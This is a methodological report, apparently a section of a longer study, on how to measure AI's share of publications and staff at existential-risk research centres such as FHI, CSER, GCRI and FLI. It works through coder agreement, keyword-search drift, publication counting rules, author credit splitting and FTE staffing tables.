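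3. They measure their agreement before discussing anything.
4. They settle disagreements by discussion, and a third person decides the rest. They keep the original codes and publish them with the final ones.
5. If a discussion changes the codebook, they go back and recode the earlier items.

The rule for settling disagreements between assessors can matter as much as the definitions. At least two people assessed 5,961 of the publications in Shackelford and colleagues' database. At least one person judged 29% of them relevant to existential risk, but two or more people agreed on only 11%. The team listed every publication that at least one person had marked as relevant, which makes sense for a bibliography, where missing a paper is worse than including an irrelevant one. Using the same rule to count AI papers would inflate AI's share.

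### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

The percentage of items on which two coders agree is a flattering measure, because they would agree on many items by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Suppose two coders classify 100 papers:

| | Coder B: AI | Coder B: not AI | Total |
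| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coder A: AI | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Coder A: not AI | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Two coders agree on 80 of 100 papers, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each coder labels 40% of the papers "AI". If they assigned labels at random at that rate, they would both choose "AI" for 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of papers and both choose "not AI" for 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so chance agreement is 0.52. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58. By a common convention this is moderate agreement, and many researchers would want at least 0.6 or 0.7 before relying on the codes.

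Correcting for chance agreement matters most when AI papers are rare. Suppose two coders review 100 papers. Both label 2 as AI and 90 as not AI, and each labels 4 others as AI that the other does not. They agree on 92% of papers, but kappa is only 0.29 because nearly all the agreement comes from easy exclusions. Shackelford and colleagues found a similar pattern, though they did not use kappa. Their assessors agreed 87% of the time over all publications, but only 56% of the time on publications that at least one of them had marked as relevant. Agreement was above that 56% average for publications on AI, and highest, at 74%, for biotechnology. AI may therefore be one of the easier subjects to code, at least when a paper is plainly about it.

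Kappa doesn't reliably show when one coder labels more papers as AI than the other, which matters here. In the table, the disagreements cancel out, and both coders get an AI share of 40%. Suppose instead that Coder A marks 18 papers as AI that B does not, and B marks only 2 that A does not. They still agree on 80 papers, and kappa is 0.59, almost the same as before, but A's AI share is now 48% and B's is 32%. Anyone measuring AI's share should therefore report each coder's share as well as kappa, and should calculate kappa separately for scope and main subject, because coders may agree on one and not the other.

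### How keyword searches create false trends

Searching for words such as "artificial intelligence" is much faster than reading, and for thousands of items it may be the only practical method. But vocabulary changes over time. FHI called its 2011 survey of experts a *Machine Intelligence Survey*, while a paper on the same subject today might use the term "frontier AI" or name a particular company's model. A fixed list of words will find a larger share of AI papers in some years than in others, and the difference will look like a change in what the centers work on.

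Suppose 30% of a center's papers are about AI in both an early and a late period. Because the search terms are recent vocabulary, the search finds 60% of the AI papers in the early period and 90% in the late one. It also wrongly flags 5% of the papers that are not about AI.

| | Early period | Late period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI papers found | 0.30 × 60% = 18% | 0.30 × 90% = 27% |
| Other papers wrongly flagged | 0.70 × 5% = 3.5% | 0.70 × 5% = 3.5% |
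| Measured AI share | 21.5% | 30.5% |
| True AI share | 30% | 30% |

The measured share rises by nine percentage points although nothing has changed. If the two periods fell on either side of 2022, the rise would look like a response to ChatGPT.

A search could plausibly miss 40% of AI papers. FHI's two lists contain twelve titles from 2013 onwards that concern AI under the medium scope, and a title search for "AI", "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" finds six of them. The six it misses include *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* and a paper on "quantilization", a way of limiting how hard an AI system pursues its goal. The search would also miss *Utility indifference*, a 2010 report on making AI systems indifferent to certain facts. Searching abstracts would help, but people writing for other specialists are the least likely to state that their subject is AI.

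The rate of false positives can also change over time. Shackelford and colleagues used a fixed list of terms, including "existential risk", "doomsday" and "human survival", and found that the share of results that were relevant fell over the years. The same could happen to an AI search after 2022, when more papers mention AI in passing or disclose using a chatbot to edit the text. If the rate of false positives in the example doubled to 10% in the late period, the measured share would be 34%.

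The team tested its list of search terms against an existing bibliography and added terms for the papers it had missed. That is good practice, but the bibliography stopped at 2013, so the test could not catch missing terms that came into use later. Anyone measuring AI's share of output should collect known AI papers from every period and check how many the search finds in each.

With those checks, it is possible to correct the measured share. If *M* is the measured share, *R* the proportion of AI papers that the search finds (its recall) and *F* the proportion of other papers it wrongly flags, the true share *T* is

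*T* = (*M* − *F*) / (*R* − *F*)

For the early period this gives (21.5 − 5) / (60 − 5) = 30%, and for the late period (30.5 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 30%. The correction works only if the measurer estimates *R* and *F* separately for each period, which requires hand-coding some papers the search flagged and some it did not. Grouping papers by the references they share avoids keywords, but someone still has to decide which groups are about AI.

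### Coding with language models

A language model can read the codebook and each paper's abstract or full text, then fill in the scope, subjects and main subject. It does not depend on a list of words, so it should classify a paper on quantilization with little trouble. It can also apply the same instructions to thousands of items in an afternoon, which two coders cannot do.

No published test appears to measure how accurately a language model can sort existential-risk centers' papers by scope and main subject. Researchers have begun to test language models as coders of political speeches by comparing them with trained people, who agree closely on some categories and rather loosely on others. Performing as well as a human coder can therefore mean different things for different categories, and a good score on whether a paper mentions AI would not imply a good score on whether AI is its main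 subject.

The closest precedent within the field is Shackelford and colleagues' neural network, an older and much simpler kind of classifier, which judged relevance to existential risk and not topic. They set it at three levels of strictness:

| Setting | Relevant papers it found (recall) | Flagged papers that were relevant (precision) | Papers flagged for each truly relevant one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
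| High recall | 96% | 24% | 4.0 |
| Medium recall | 75% | 33% | 2.3 |
| Low recall | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |

The last column, recall divided by precision, is the one that matters for counting. The high-recall setting is best for a reader who doesn't want to miss anything, but it would overstate the number of relevant papers fourfold. The low-recall setting misses half of the relevant papers but still gets the total about right, because its false alarms happen to equal its misses. A classifier that is wrong about many individual papers can therefore estimate a share well, but only while the two kinds of error balance, and there is no reason to expect that balance to last for twenty years.

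The measurer should therefore test a language model the same way as a keyword search, on hand-coded papers from every period and every center. Two people should code these papers by the procedure above before anyone runs the model, and nobody should use them to write or adjust the model's instructions. The measurer can then calculate recall and false positives for each period and apply the same correction formula.

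A test set of 100 randomly chosen papers is too small to measure recall precisely. If 30% of a period's papers are about AI, the sample will contain about 30 AI papers. If the model finds 90% of them, the standard error is about 5.5 percentage points, so a recall of 90% is hard to distinguish from one of 80%. In the late period of the keyword example, assuming a recall of 80% instead of 90% would raise the corrected AI share from 30% to 34%.

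Some precautions are specific to language models. The measurer should use one version of one model for the whole series, because coding each year's papers with that year's model would add a new kind of drift to the data. The model should get the same kind of text for every item, because older reports often lack abstracts and a model given only a title will miss more. Shackelford and colleagues left out publications without abstracts for that reason. Authors' names should be removed, because a model that has learned from its training data that Stuart Armstrong works on AI safety may classify his paper on identical agents as AI work. A well-informed human coder could make the same mistake. A majority vote among several models is no substitute for human coders, since models trained on much the same text are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

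## Counting publications

Two teams have counted publications on existential and global catastrophic risk, but neither sorted them by center. Their totals are still useful for comparing a center with the field as a whole. If AI makes up about a quarter of everything published under these names, a center with 70% of its publications on AI is far above the field's average. The evidence on individual centers comes from lists compiled by the centers or their readers, and most of these lists have gaps.

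### AI's share of the whole literature

For *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), Jehn, Engler and colleagues searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work, for documents that mention "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in the title, abstract or, where available, full text. On 3 July 2024, the search returned 3,437 documents.

The team then linked documents that share references, a method called bibliographic coupling. A shared reference counts for less if many documents cite it. A work that only two documents cite adds 1/2 to the link between them, and a work that a hundred cite adds 1/100 to the link between each pair. Without this adjustment, widely cited founding texts would make much of the field look alike. A program then split the resulting network into clusters of closely linked documents.

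The team set aside roughly half the documents because they shared no references with the main group, along with very weakly linked documents and clusters of five or fewer. After reading titles and abstracts, the team voted out eight clusters that had nothing to do with global catastrophe. Some researchers, for instance, use "existential risk" for the danger an illness poses to one patient. The team also removed three small clusters that held hardly any relevant documents. That left 1,105 documents, 32% of the original search, in ten clusters: foundations, AI, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food security and resilience, risk management, reasoning about risk, and emerging biotechnology.

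Output grew from about 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. AI was the largest topic, with climate change a close second, and usually accounted for about a quarter of a year's publications. Governance and foundational work dominated from 2000 to 2010, but Jehn and colleagues report that the clusters' proportions "stayed fairly similar" after that. They do not list a rise in AI's share among the main changes, which were a steady decline in governance, a jump in pandemic papers in 2020 and the start of the food security cluster in 2015.

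AI's share stayed at about a quarter while the total grew from 10 papers to 150, so the number of AI papers grew perhaps fifteenfold, from two or three to about 38.

The same team also writes that the field's attention to AI risk "has intensified over time", but does not reconcile this with the stable proportions. They may be referring to the number of papers, the period before 2010, or the AI content of papers in other clusters. The statement about proportions is probably the better guide because it describes a chart of each cluster's yearly share, but it cannot rule out growth in mixed work.

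Like the primary-topic rule, clustering puts each document in only one category. But the program assigns documents by what they cite, which can give odd results. Ord's *The Precipice* landed in the food security cluster, although Ord rates AI as the largest single risk. The AI cluster is broad, and includes papers on the moral status of digital minds, papers on the near-term harms of existing systems, and papers arguing that the danger is overstated. AI also turns up in most other clusters. Papers on biased medical AI during COVID-19 are under pandemics, for example, and in the cluster on reasoning about risk, most papers about a specific danger are about AI or other technology. The field's AI share would therefore be well above a quarter under the any-AI rule.

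In 2020, the total number of documents fell, pandemic papers rose, and every other cluster shrank or stayed level. Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers put their usual subjects aside to work on COVID-19. A comparison that starts in 2020 could therefore show AI rising afterwards only because researchers went back to their old work. The data also include only one full year after the release of ChatGPT, so they can hardly show whether any change after 2022 has lasted.

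### What a search for two phrases misses

Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, even though it is the oldest man-made threat to civilization. Jehn and colleagues explain that nuclear researchers built a separate literature decades before anyone coined "existential risk" and see no need for the term. Ecosystem collapse is nearly absent too, probably for the same reason. Research on AI risk developed alongside the term, so its researchers are more likely to use it. This makes AI's share of the documents found larger than its share of all research on global catastrophes.

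Another gap works in the opposite direction, because much technical research on AI safety appears on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum and never reaches a journal. Jehn and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Kirchner and others gathered such research from many sources and found that only a small fraction had gone through traditional academic channels. The search also misses formal papers that use neither phrase, including one of the team's own, on growing seaweed as food after a nuclear war.

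The half of the documents that fell outside the network also included relevant work. The researchers checked these documents by hand, and the relevant ones they describe include six on AI, among them a 2022 report by Joe Carlsmith on whether power-seeking AI could be an existential risk. Some had dropped out only because OpenAlex's list of their references was faulty or missing. The true AI share is above a quarter if AI documents dropped out more often than others and below a quarter if they dropped out less often, but the study does not establish which happened.

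The older count comes from The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA), a crowd-sourced bibliography built at CSER and described by Shackelford and colleagues. Its search uses many more phrases than these two, so it depends less on the field's jargon. Volunteers see titles and abstracts in random order and mark whether each publication is relevant and which classes of risk, including AI, it concerns. By 31 August 2018 the database held 12,635 publications. Volunteers had assessed 10,001 of them, and 2,313 had been judged relevant by at least one person.

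TERRA suits this measurement better than clustering does, because people assign each publication's subject instead of inferring it from reference lists. A publication can have several classes, so counting those marked "AI" follows the any-AI rule. Shackelford and colleagues chart the number of publications in each class only for the whole period, but anyone can download the bibliography and calculate yearly shares.

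The bibliography draws only on Scopus, a commercial database that consists mostly of journal articles and lacks many books on the subject. Most preprints and forum posts are also missing. Eight of the 19 people who assessed at least 500 publications worked at CSER, so the labels partly reflect one center's view of the field. On the project's website, CSER still lists separate bibliographies for single risks, such as AI, as "to be announced".

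### Finding the centers in the data

Neither database can simply list FHI's or CSER's papers. OpenAlex mainly records universities, not the centers within them, so a paper from FHI can't be told apart from one from any other part of Oxford. Jehn and colleagues could identify the centers only indirectly, by noting that many of the most prolific authors work at ALLFED, GCRI, CSER or FHI.

Jehn and colleagues have archived their dataset for public use, so a researcher could work around this by matching the names on each document against lists of each center's staff and the years they worked there. Databases often list the same person with and without a middle initial, and the researcher would have to merge those entries. People with several affiliations are harder to assign. David Denkenberger, who with Baum has published the most documents in the dataset, gave three affiliations on the TERRA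 paper: the University of Alaska, ALLFED and GCRI. Most of his work is about feeding people after a catastrophe. Crediting all of it to GCRI would sharply lower GCRI's AI share, even though GCRI's own staff had not changed subject. If GCRI's staff wrote ten papers, five of them on AI, and Denkenberger added ten on food, the share would fall from 50% to 25%.

### Two lists from CSER

CSER used to publish regular reports to its management board, each with a list of publications that can be coded by hand. The list for May to October 2018 has twelve papers by CSER researchers. The list for October 2019 to January 2020 has six peer-reviewed papers and six reports. The counts below come from titles and abstracts.

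| | May to October 2018 | October 2019 to January 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Items listed | 12 | 12 |
| AI as main subject, narrow scope | 0 (0%) | 1 (8%) |
| AI as main subject, medium scope | 3 (25%) | 2 (17%) |
| AI as main subject, wide scope | 4 (33%) | 2 (17%) |
| AI as any subject, medium scope | 3 (25%) | 3 (25%) |

The three AI papers from 2018 are all about how to describe or measure AI. One proposes nine "facets" for tracking how the technology develops, one covers the costs that measures of AI progress usually leave out, such as data and human oversight, and one sets out a plan for an "atlas" comparing human, animal and machine intelligence. None of their abstracts mentions danger, so the narrow scope includes none of them. The fourth paper under the wide scope is about whether someone who is still deciding what to do can assign a probability to doing it. Its abstract does not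 mention AI, but CSER filed it under "Issues in decision theory relevant to advanced artificial intelligence", so a coder does not have to guess whether the researchers had AI in mind.

In the later list, one AI paper discusses how openly researchers should share AI work that others could misuse, and the other defines "transformative AI" as AI that would change society as much as past general-purpose technologies did. Only the second clearly fits the narrow scope. The hardest case is a paper on privacy and "personalised targeting", which means using inferred personal data to tailor messages to individuals. This often involves AI, but the abstract doesn't mention AI, and the table leaves the paper out. Including it would raise the medium-scope share for that period to 25%. The mixed item is a report by Luke Kemp and Catherine Rhodes on the international governance of eight hazards, including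 AI, and two underlying drivers of risk.

The other items on CSER's two lists cover subjects as varied as high-yield farming, the debts of Japanese tsunami victims, the ethics of human extinction, and the army and coinage of the Western Roman Empire. Over both periods, AI was the main subject of 5 of the 24 items, or 21%, which is close to the field's share of a quarter and far from a majority. The numbers are small, though, and if these items are treated as a random sample of CSER's work, the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 40%. The fall from 25% to 17% is a difference of one paper and should not count as a trend.

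The lists also provide a test of searches that rely on the field's vocabulary. Of the 24 items, 8 use "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" in the title or abstract, but none of the 5 AI items does. A search of titles and abstracts for these terms would have put CSER's AI share at zero. OpenAlex sometimes has the full text, which might bring back one or two of the AI papers, but the result suggests that such searches can badly undercount AI work at these centers.

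Neither list covers a full year. In its *Six Month Report* (2018), CSER claimed seventeen papers and a book for the preceding half-year. The highlights included *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a widely discussed report whose joint lead author, Shahar Avin, worked at CSER. That report falls a few months outside the period covered by the table's first column. A fuller count could add the 2018 list and those in CSER's *Six Month Report* (2019) and *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report*, which covers May to September 2020.

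These lists cannot be used to test either of the suspected turning points. CSER had no postdocs before autumn 2015, and its researchers began finishing papers only in 2017, so there is too little earlier output to show a change around 2015. The lists end in January 2020, nearly three years before ChatGPT was released. No coded list for 2024 to 2026 appears to exist, so whether CSER's papers have moved towards AI since 2022 is unknown. Finding out would require coding the publications on the center's website.

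### What counts as a publication

None of the five AI items in the CSER lists appeared in a journal. Two are preprints, two are AI conference papers and one appeared in a volume of conference proceedings. Eleven of the other items are journal articles. This difference is normal, because AI researchers publish mainly through conferences and preprints, while philosophers and ecologists publish in journals. Counting only journal articles would therefore put CSER's AI share at 0% in both periods.

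Other choices push the share up or down, as the list for 2018 shows:

| What counts | AI items | All items | AI share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Journal articles only | 0 | 7 | 0% |
| All papers by CSER researchers | 3 | 12 | 25% |
| The same, without preprints | 2 | 11 | 18% |
| The same, with Martin Rees's new book as one item | 3 | 13 | 23% |
| The same, with the book as five items | 3 | 17 | 18% |
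| All papers, with outsiders' papers in an issue CSER edited | 3 | 24 | 13% |
| All papers, with four policy briefs | 6 | 16 | 38% |

The outsiders' papers come from a special issue of the journal *Futures* that a CSER researcher edited. Twelve of its fifteen papers came from outside CSER, and judging by their titles, none of the twelve is mainly about AI. They show what CSER wanted to encourage, but they don't belong in the main count because CSER did not write them. The four policy briefs were for the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, and three dealt with AI and one with biological engineering. The last row assumes that CSER wrote all four within the six months, which may not be true. It is included only to show how much such work could affect the result.

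Books are hard to count because each takes years to write but appears as one item on a publication list. Rees's *On the Future* (2018) deals with threats to humanity in general. In the 2018 report, CSER also announced four books for early 2019, on extremes, biological extinction, the law after the Fukushima disaster, and population ethics. None of these is about AI either. Counting a book as five or ten items is arbitrary, so it is better to count it as one, then check whether a heavier weight changes the conclusion. At CSER, it would lower the AI share.

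A sensible rule for the main series is to count each piece of research once, whatever its form, and date it by its first public version. Conference papers, preprints and research reports then count the same as journal articles. Policy briefs, which usually restate research for a particular reader, can go in a separate tally.

Forum posts are the hardest to handle, since they range from a paragraph of speculation to work as thorough as a journal article. Leaving them out would mostly remove AI work, but including them all would give a researcher who posts every week more weight than one who publishes a book. A post could count if it presents finished research that has not appeared elsewhere. If there is also a paper, the post and the paper should count as one item, but the coder should read both, because the post may be clearer about the subject. In 2021 FHI researchers published a mathematical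 paper on machines that learn by imitating a teacher. The accompanying forum post explained that the paper concerned "mesa-optimizers", trained systems that develop goals of their own, but the paper did not use the term.

### Sharing papers between co-authors

The AI papers at CSER had more outside authors than the others. "Mapping Intelligence", the plan for an atlas, has 16 authors, and three of them (Avin, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Price) can reasonably be counted as CSER's. The other two AI papers in the 2018 list have six authors each, with one from CSER on the first and two on the second. If CSER gets credit only for its fraction of the authors, its AI output for the half-year is

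3/16 + 1/6 + 2/6 = 0.69 papers.

CSER researchers wrote most of the other nine papers alone or with each other, so by the same method these count as about 7.5 papers. The main exception is the study of farming, which had one CSER author out of 28. The AI share is then 0.69 out of 8.2, or about 8%, compared with 25% when counting whole papers.

Both figures are correct. The higher one shows which subjects CSER was involved in, and the lower one is closer to where its researchers' effort went, though it is still rough because authors rarely contribute equally. A series that combines centers needs the divided count, because Allan Dafoe and Miles Brundage, both then associated with FHI, also co-wrote one of these AI papers, which would otherwise be counted once for each center.

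The problem of the two Cambridge centers comes up again in the later list, because Jess Whittlestone, who co-wrote both of its AI items, belonged to both CSER and CFI. If each center gets half the credit for these items, CSER has one AI item out of eleven, or 9%. Ross Gruetzemacher, the first author on one of them, was also a summer visitor at CSER, not a member of staff.

### FHI and the missing denominator

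Estimates of FHI's AI share vary widely with the evidence used. Under the medium scope, 12 (35%) of the 34 archived technical reports and other papers rescued from its website count as AI work (see the previous section). But those papers are only a small part of FHI's output, and Sandberg's final report describes the rest by theme, without the complete list needed to calculate a yearly share.

A yearly survey of AI safety research points to a much higher figure. One reviewer published it from 2016 to 2021 to help donors decide which organizations to support. It covered FHI, CSER and GCRI along with groups that work only on AI, and it is probably the closest thing to a year-by-year record of these centers' AI papers. The 2021 edition discusses seven pieces of research led by FHI. Five are about AI, which looks like a share of 71%. Those five include a proposal for AI systems that do not lie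 and a test of whether language models repeat common human misconceptions. The other two are the resilience report *Future Proof* and a paper arguing that the total value humanity can create is finite.

The reviewer warned that the survey covered the centers' other work only cursorily, and added that FHI had also produced "a variety of pieces on biorisk and other similar subjects", which the reviewer had not read. The survey therefore gives the number of AI papers but not the total output needed to calculate AI's share. Five of the seven FHI items counted were on AI. If FHI published ten more items on other subjects that year, AI's share was 5 out of 17, or 29%. If it published twenty more, the share was 5 out of 27, or 19%.

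The numerator also has problems. After the 2018 edition, CSER's executive director, Ó hÉigeartaigh, posted a list of 14 publications that the survey had left out. Twelve were on other subjects, such as waterbird conservation, invasive species and animal brains, so their omission is unsurprising. The other two were AI papers, and both are among the three AI papers in CSER's own list for May to October 2018. The reviewer may have judged that they had too little to do with safety. Either way, the survey is not a full count of AI work under the medium scope. It excluded work on bias in present-day systems and on AI's effects on employment, so it comes closer to the narrow scope.

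Year-to-year growth in the survey's lists is also hard to interpret. The reviewer read more widely over time and added organizations, so part of any increase comes from better coverage. Each edition also ran from December to November, so one December conference could move several of a center's papers into a different year's count. The surveys are still useful for checking that the hand-coded list includes every FHI or CSER paper they mention.

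The survey also shows what FHI's count lost when its governance team left in 2021 to become GovAI, which had its own entry that year with ten pieces of research. Most were about AI, but one surveyed new cryptographic technologies and another studied whether a country's past firmness in a crisis leads others to expect firmness again. Anyone who adds GovAI's output back to FHI's therefore has to code each piece by topic rather than count them all as AI research.

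The evidence for FHI supports a rough range for AI's share of its publications, but not year-by-year figures. The share was substantial, probably a third or more in FHI's later years, but without a complete list of papers it is unclear whether it ever passed half. Compiling one would mean searching by name for what each FHI researcher published while employed there.

### GCRI

No coded, year-by-year count of GCRI's papers appears to exist either. GCRI keeps a bibliography on its website, but the center chooses what to list there, and Shackelford and colleagues point out that such lists from research centers have no stated search method or rules for inclusion.

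The study by Jehn and colleagues offers a partial view through Baum, one of the field's two most prolific authors. He dominates the foundations cluster, not the AI cluster. The works of his that the study mentions cover the classification of risks, the case for caring about the far future, geoengineering, food supplies after a disaster, and the limits of evidence about natural catastrophes, and none is mainly about AI. This is weak evidence for a low AI share, because the study's search favored papers that use the field's general terms and, as the CSER lists show, easily missed AI papers.

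GCRI publishes on AI, but its broad approach makes the work hard to classify. *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks*, a paper by Baum, Barrett and others that GCRI introduced in its *September Newsletter*, draws lessons for AI from four better-studied risks: biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids. The primary-topic rule counts it as AI work because the lessons are for AI. It scores 0 under the AI-only rule, 1 under the any-AI rule, and 0.2 under an equal split across its five subjects. At a center that publishes a handful of papers a year and tends to compare risks, a few papers like this could change whether AI appears to be its main subject.

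The four rules will therefore probably give more varied results for GCRI than for FHI. It makes sense to code GCRI's list in full, since it is short, and to keep papers by staff separate from those by affiliates such as Denkenberger.

### Weighting by citations

A simple count gives an obscure workshop paper the same weight as a famous book. Weighting each item by its citations would count influential work more and would greatly change the result for FHI. Jehn and colleagues found that the most prominent works in the field, by citations and by OpenAlex's relevance score, were Bostrom's 2002 paper, the 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* and *The Precipice*. But Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has more citations than any of them.

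Suppose a center publishes ten items in a year, a book on AI with 1,820 citations and nine items on other subjects with 20 each. AI then accounts for 10% of the items but 91% of the citations. A citation-weighted series for FHI would probably spike sharply in 2014, when *Superintelligence* was published, and the following years would look like a retreat from AI even if FHI's researchers were writing more about it.

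Age and discipline also distort the weights. A paper from 2012 has had far longer to collect citations than one from 2022, and machine learning papers tend to collect them faster than philosophy or law papers. Dividing each item's citations by the average for its field and year removes much of this distortion, but it also removes some of the attention the weighting was meant to capture, because it compares AI papers only with other AI papers. Citations reflect how other people responded to a center's work, so a citation-weighted share is a poor guide to what the center's researchers chose to work on. It can still accompany the plain count, calculated with and without the most-cited item.

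## Counting staff

Staff numbers can show a change of direction before papers do, and they help check publication lists, many of which have gaps. But staff pages give names and job titles, which often reveal little about what people work on.

### Building a yearly record

The basic record is a table with one row per person per year, giving the person's title, start and end dates, fraction of full-time work, type of post and subjects. A researcher can fill it in from the archived copy of the staff page closest to a fixed date each year, say 1 October, and use annual reports to help confirm who was there.

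One source is not enough for counting staff, because staff pages go out of date. In January 2026 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute still described Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as CSER's executive director, although CSER had listed that as his former job a year earlier. In August 2026 a directory kept by CSaP still listed four people in research jobs at CSER that the center's own page had marked as former by January 2025. Outside estimates can be worse. The jobs-site profile *Future of Life Institute* gives FLI 62 employees, while FLI's own page lists 38 people.

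Job advertisements show the staff a center sought, who may differ from the staff it hired. Future of Life Institute's *The Future of Humanity Institute is Hiring* advertised a fellowship in technical AI safety at FHI's Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre. It included a vacancy number, which helps a coder avoid counting a repeated advertisement twice. Around the start of 2018 FHI was advertising two internships, both on AI, but a 100% AI share from two internships is weak evidence about an institute with dozens of people. Some advertisements name no subject. In early 2020 CSER was recruiting up to four researchers "from any relevant field", so a coder could not classify those posts until someone filled them.

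The source of a salary is also a poor guide to whether someone works on AI. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) describes a grant filed under risks from advanced AI that also covered earlier support for hiring Piers Millett, a biosecurity specialist. Classifying staff by the funder's category would count him as an AI researcher.

### Heads, hours and who belongs

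A count of heads treats a part-time assistant and a full-time professor alike. Full-time equivalents (FTE) correct for this by counting a half-time post as 0.5. If person *i* works a fraction *f* of full time and spends a fraction *a* of that time on AI, the AI share of staff is

AI share = Σ(*f*ᵢ × *a*ᵢ) / Σ*f*ᵢ

Suppose a center has three full-time AI researchers, three half-time researchers on other risks and two full-time administrators.

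| | AI | All | AI share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads, everyone | 3 | 8 | 38% |
| Heads, researchers only | 3 | 6 | 50% |
| FTE, everyone | 3 | 6.5 | 46% |
| FTE, researchers only | 3 | 4.5 | 67% |

Administrators support all the research, so counting them as "not AI" lowers AI's share for no good reason. Leaving them out is simpler than dividing their time in proportion to the researchers' time, and it gives the same answer. At FLI, though, communications staff produce much of the output and should be counted.

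People who work on several risks need a value of *a* between 0 and 1. Few centers publish timesheets, so the best substitute is each person's reported work for the year. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) reported that in 2017 Andrew Snyder-Beattie published three papers on biosecurity, began setting up a larger biosecurity team and worked on a model of the Fermi paradox (the puzzle of why we see no aliens). His AI fraction that year was probably close to zero. Other people, particularly directors, are much harder to code, and splitting their time equally among their reported subjects is about the best a coder can do.

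Affiliates and students are a bigger problem, because a center can have more of them than it has employees. In January 2025 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) listed 18 full-time staff and 26 research affiliates. The affiliates include Allan Dafoe and Seth Baum, whose main jobs are elsewhere, so counting them in full would credit CSER with other organizations' work. The main series should therefore count only paid posts, and a separate tally should cover affiliates, visitors and students.

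### FHI from three researchers to forty

Sandberg recalls that FHI had only three salaried researchers besides the director in its first years. AI risk was discussed regularly but was not yet a core part of the academic research. The first technical AI safety researchers were Stuart Armstrong, hired in 2011, and Daniel Dewey, hired in 2012. The share of researchers hired for AI work is therefore 0% before 2011. By 2012 at least two researchers had been hired for AI work, but the total is uncertain because a new program on future technology was also bringing in researchers. Two would be 40% of a staff of five and 20% of a staff of ten.

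The best year for an estimate is 2016, because the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* describes individuals' work in enough detail to code it. It reports that the institute grew by a third that year, to about 24 people including research associates. About eight of them worked mainly on AI: Bostrom, Armstrong, Owain Evans, Jan Leike, Miles Brundage, Carrick Flynn, and the associates Dafoe and Katja Grace. Another four (Eric Drexler, Sandberg, Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt) worked partly on AI. The AI share was therefore about 33% under the primary-topic rule and 50% under the any-AI rule. It would be higher among researchers alone, since the 24 include support staff.

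FHI hired seven people in the same year. Brundage, Leike and Flynn worked on AI, Millett worked on biotechnology, and one ran the office. The other two, William MacAskill and Hilary Greaves, came to set up a separate institute for effective altruism, the study of how to do the most good. AI accounts for three of the seven hires (43%), or three of four (75%) excluding the administrator and the two founders. Counting only new hires shows the direction of change but exaggerates it, because it leaves out existing staff.

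The type of post matters when counting staff. Dafoe, for example, was a research associate with a job at Yale in 2016, then moved to FHI in 2017 to lead its governance team. This change wouldn't appear in a headcount that includes associates, but it would appear in an FTE count as a new full-time AI post.

A coder could repeat the 2016 exercise for 2017, because the Future of Humanity Institute (2017) reported on its researchers individually. Counting the institute's research areas would be quicker but less informative, because they differed in size. Its *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017) lists four areas, two of them on AI.

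FHI peaked at around 40 staff just before the pandemic, and Sandberg dates its most crowded point to October 2019. By then it had a biosecurity team as well as its AI safety researchers and the governance team, which became its largest. But the largest team could have had eight people or twenty, so the share of staff working on AI can't be calculated from the total. Including the institute's interns, summer fellows, doctoral students and young researchers on a two-year scholars program could also change the result a good deal.

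The Philosophy Faculty froze hiring and fundraising from 2020. Without new hires, the share of a center's staff working on AI can change only when people switch subject or leave, as the governance team did in 2021. People on short contracts also leave first, so the mix of remaining staff may reflect contract lengths more than research plans.

| Period | What the record provides | AI share of staff |
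| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2011 | Three salaried researchers, none hired for AI safety | 0% by purpose of hire |
| 2011 to 2012 | First two AI safety hires, uncertain total | No reliable estimate |
| 2013 to 2015 | Would need archived staff pages | Not yet coded |
| 2016 | About 24 people, with work described by name | About 33% to 50% |
| 2017 | Updates on individual researchers | Possible, not yet coded |
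| 2018 to 2019 | Peak of about 40, without team sizes | No reliable estimate |
| 2020 to 2024 | Freeze and departures, website frozen from 2022 | No reliable estimate |

Archived staff pages could fill several of these gaps. *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* would help, since it is meant to list every research fellow, though not support staff. The current record supports a rise in the share of staff working on AI from zero to between a third and a half by 2016, but it does not show whether they were ever a majority.

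### FLI's titles and its actual work

The Future of Life Institute's *Annual Report 2024* names 22 staff, not counting the executive director, whom it lists with the board. Four of the 22 (18%) have AI in their job titles: the head of military AI, the AI and national security lead, the AI safety summit lead and the principal AI safety strategist. By this measure, FLI looks like a generalist organization with a small AI section.

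The work described in the same report looks very different. The policy projects dealt with the European Union's AI Act, an AI summit in Seoul, a California bill on AI safety, an index grading AI companies, a treaty on autonomous weapons and a campaign against deepfakes, all of which count as AI under the medium scope. The Futures program, which explores how technology could turn out well, had three AI projects and one mixed project. The mixed project was a joint letter with The Elders, a group of former leaders, about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The main communications project was a contest for creative work about superintelligence.

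Recoding the list by duties puts ten people in policy, four in Futures, five in communications and three in operations and grants. Most of the titles make the person's team clear, and the departments on FLI's later staff page settle the rest.

| Who counts as AI staff in 2024 | AI staff | All staff | AI share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People with AI in their titles | 4 | 22 | 18% |
| The policy team | 10 | 22 | 45% |
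| Policy and Futures | 14 | 22 | 64% |
| Policy, Futures and communications | 19 | 22 | 86% |
| The same, leaving out operations and grants | 19 | 19 | 100% |

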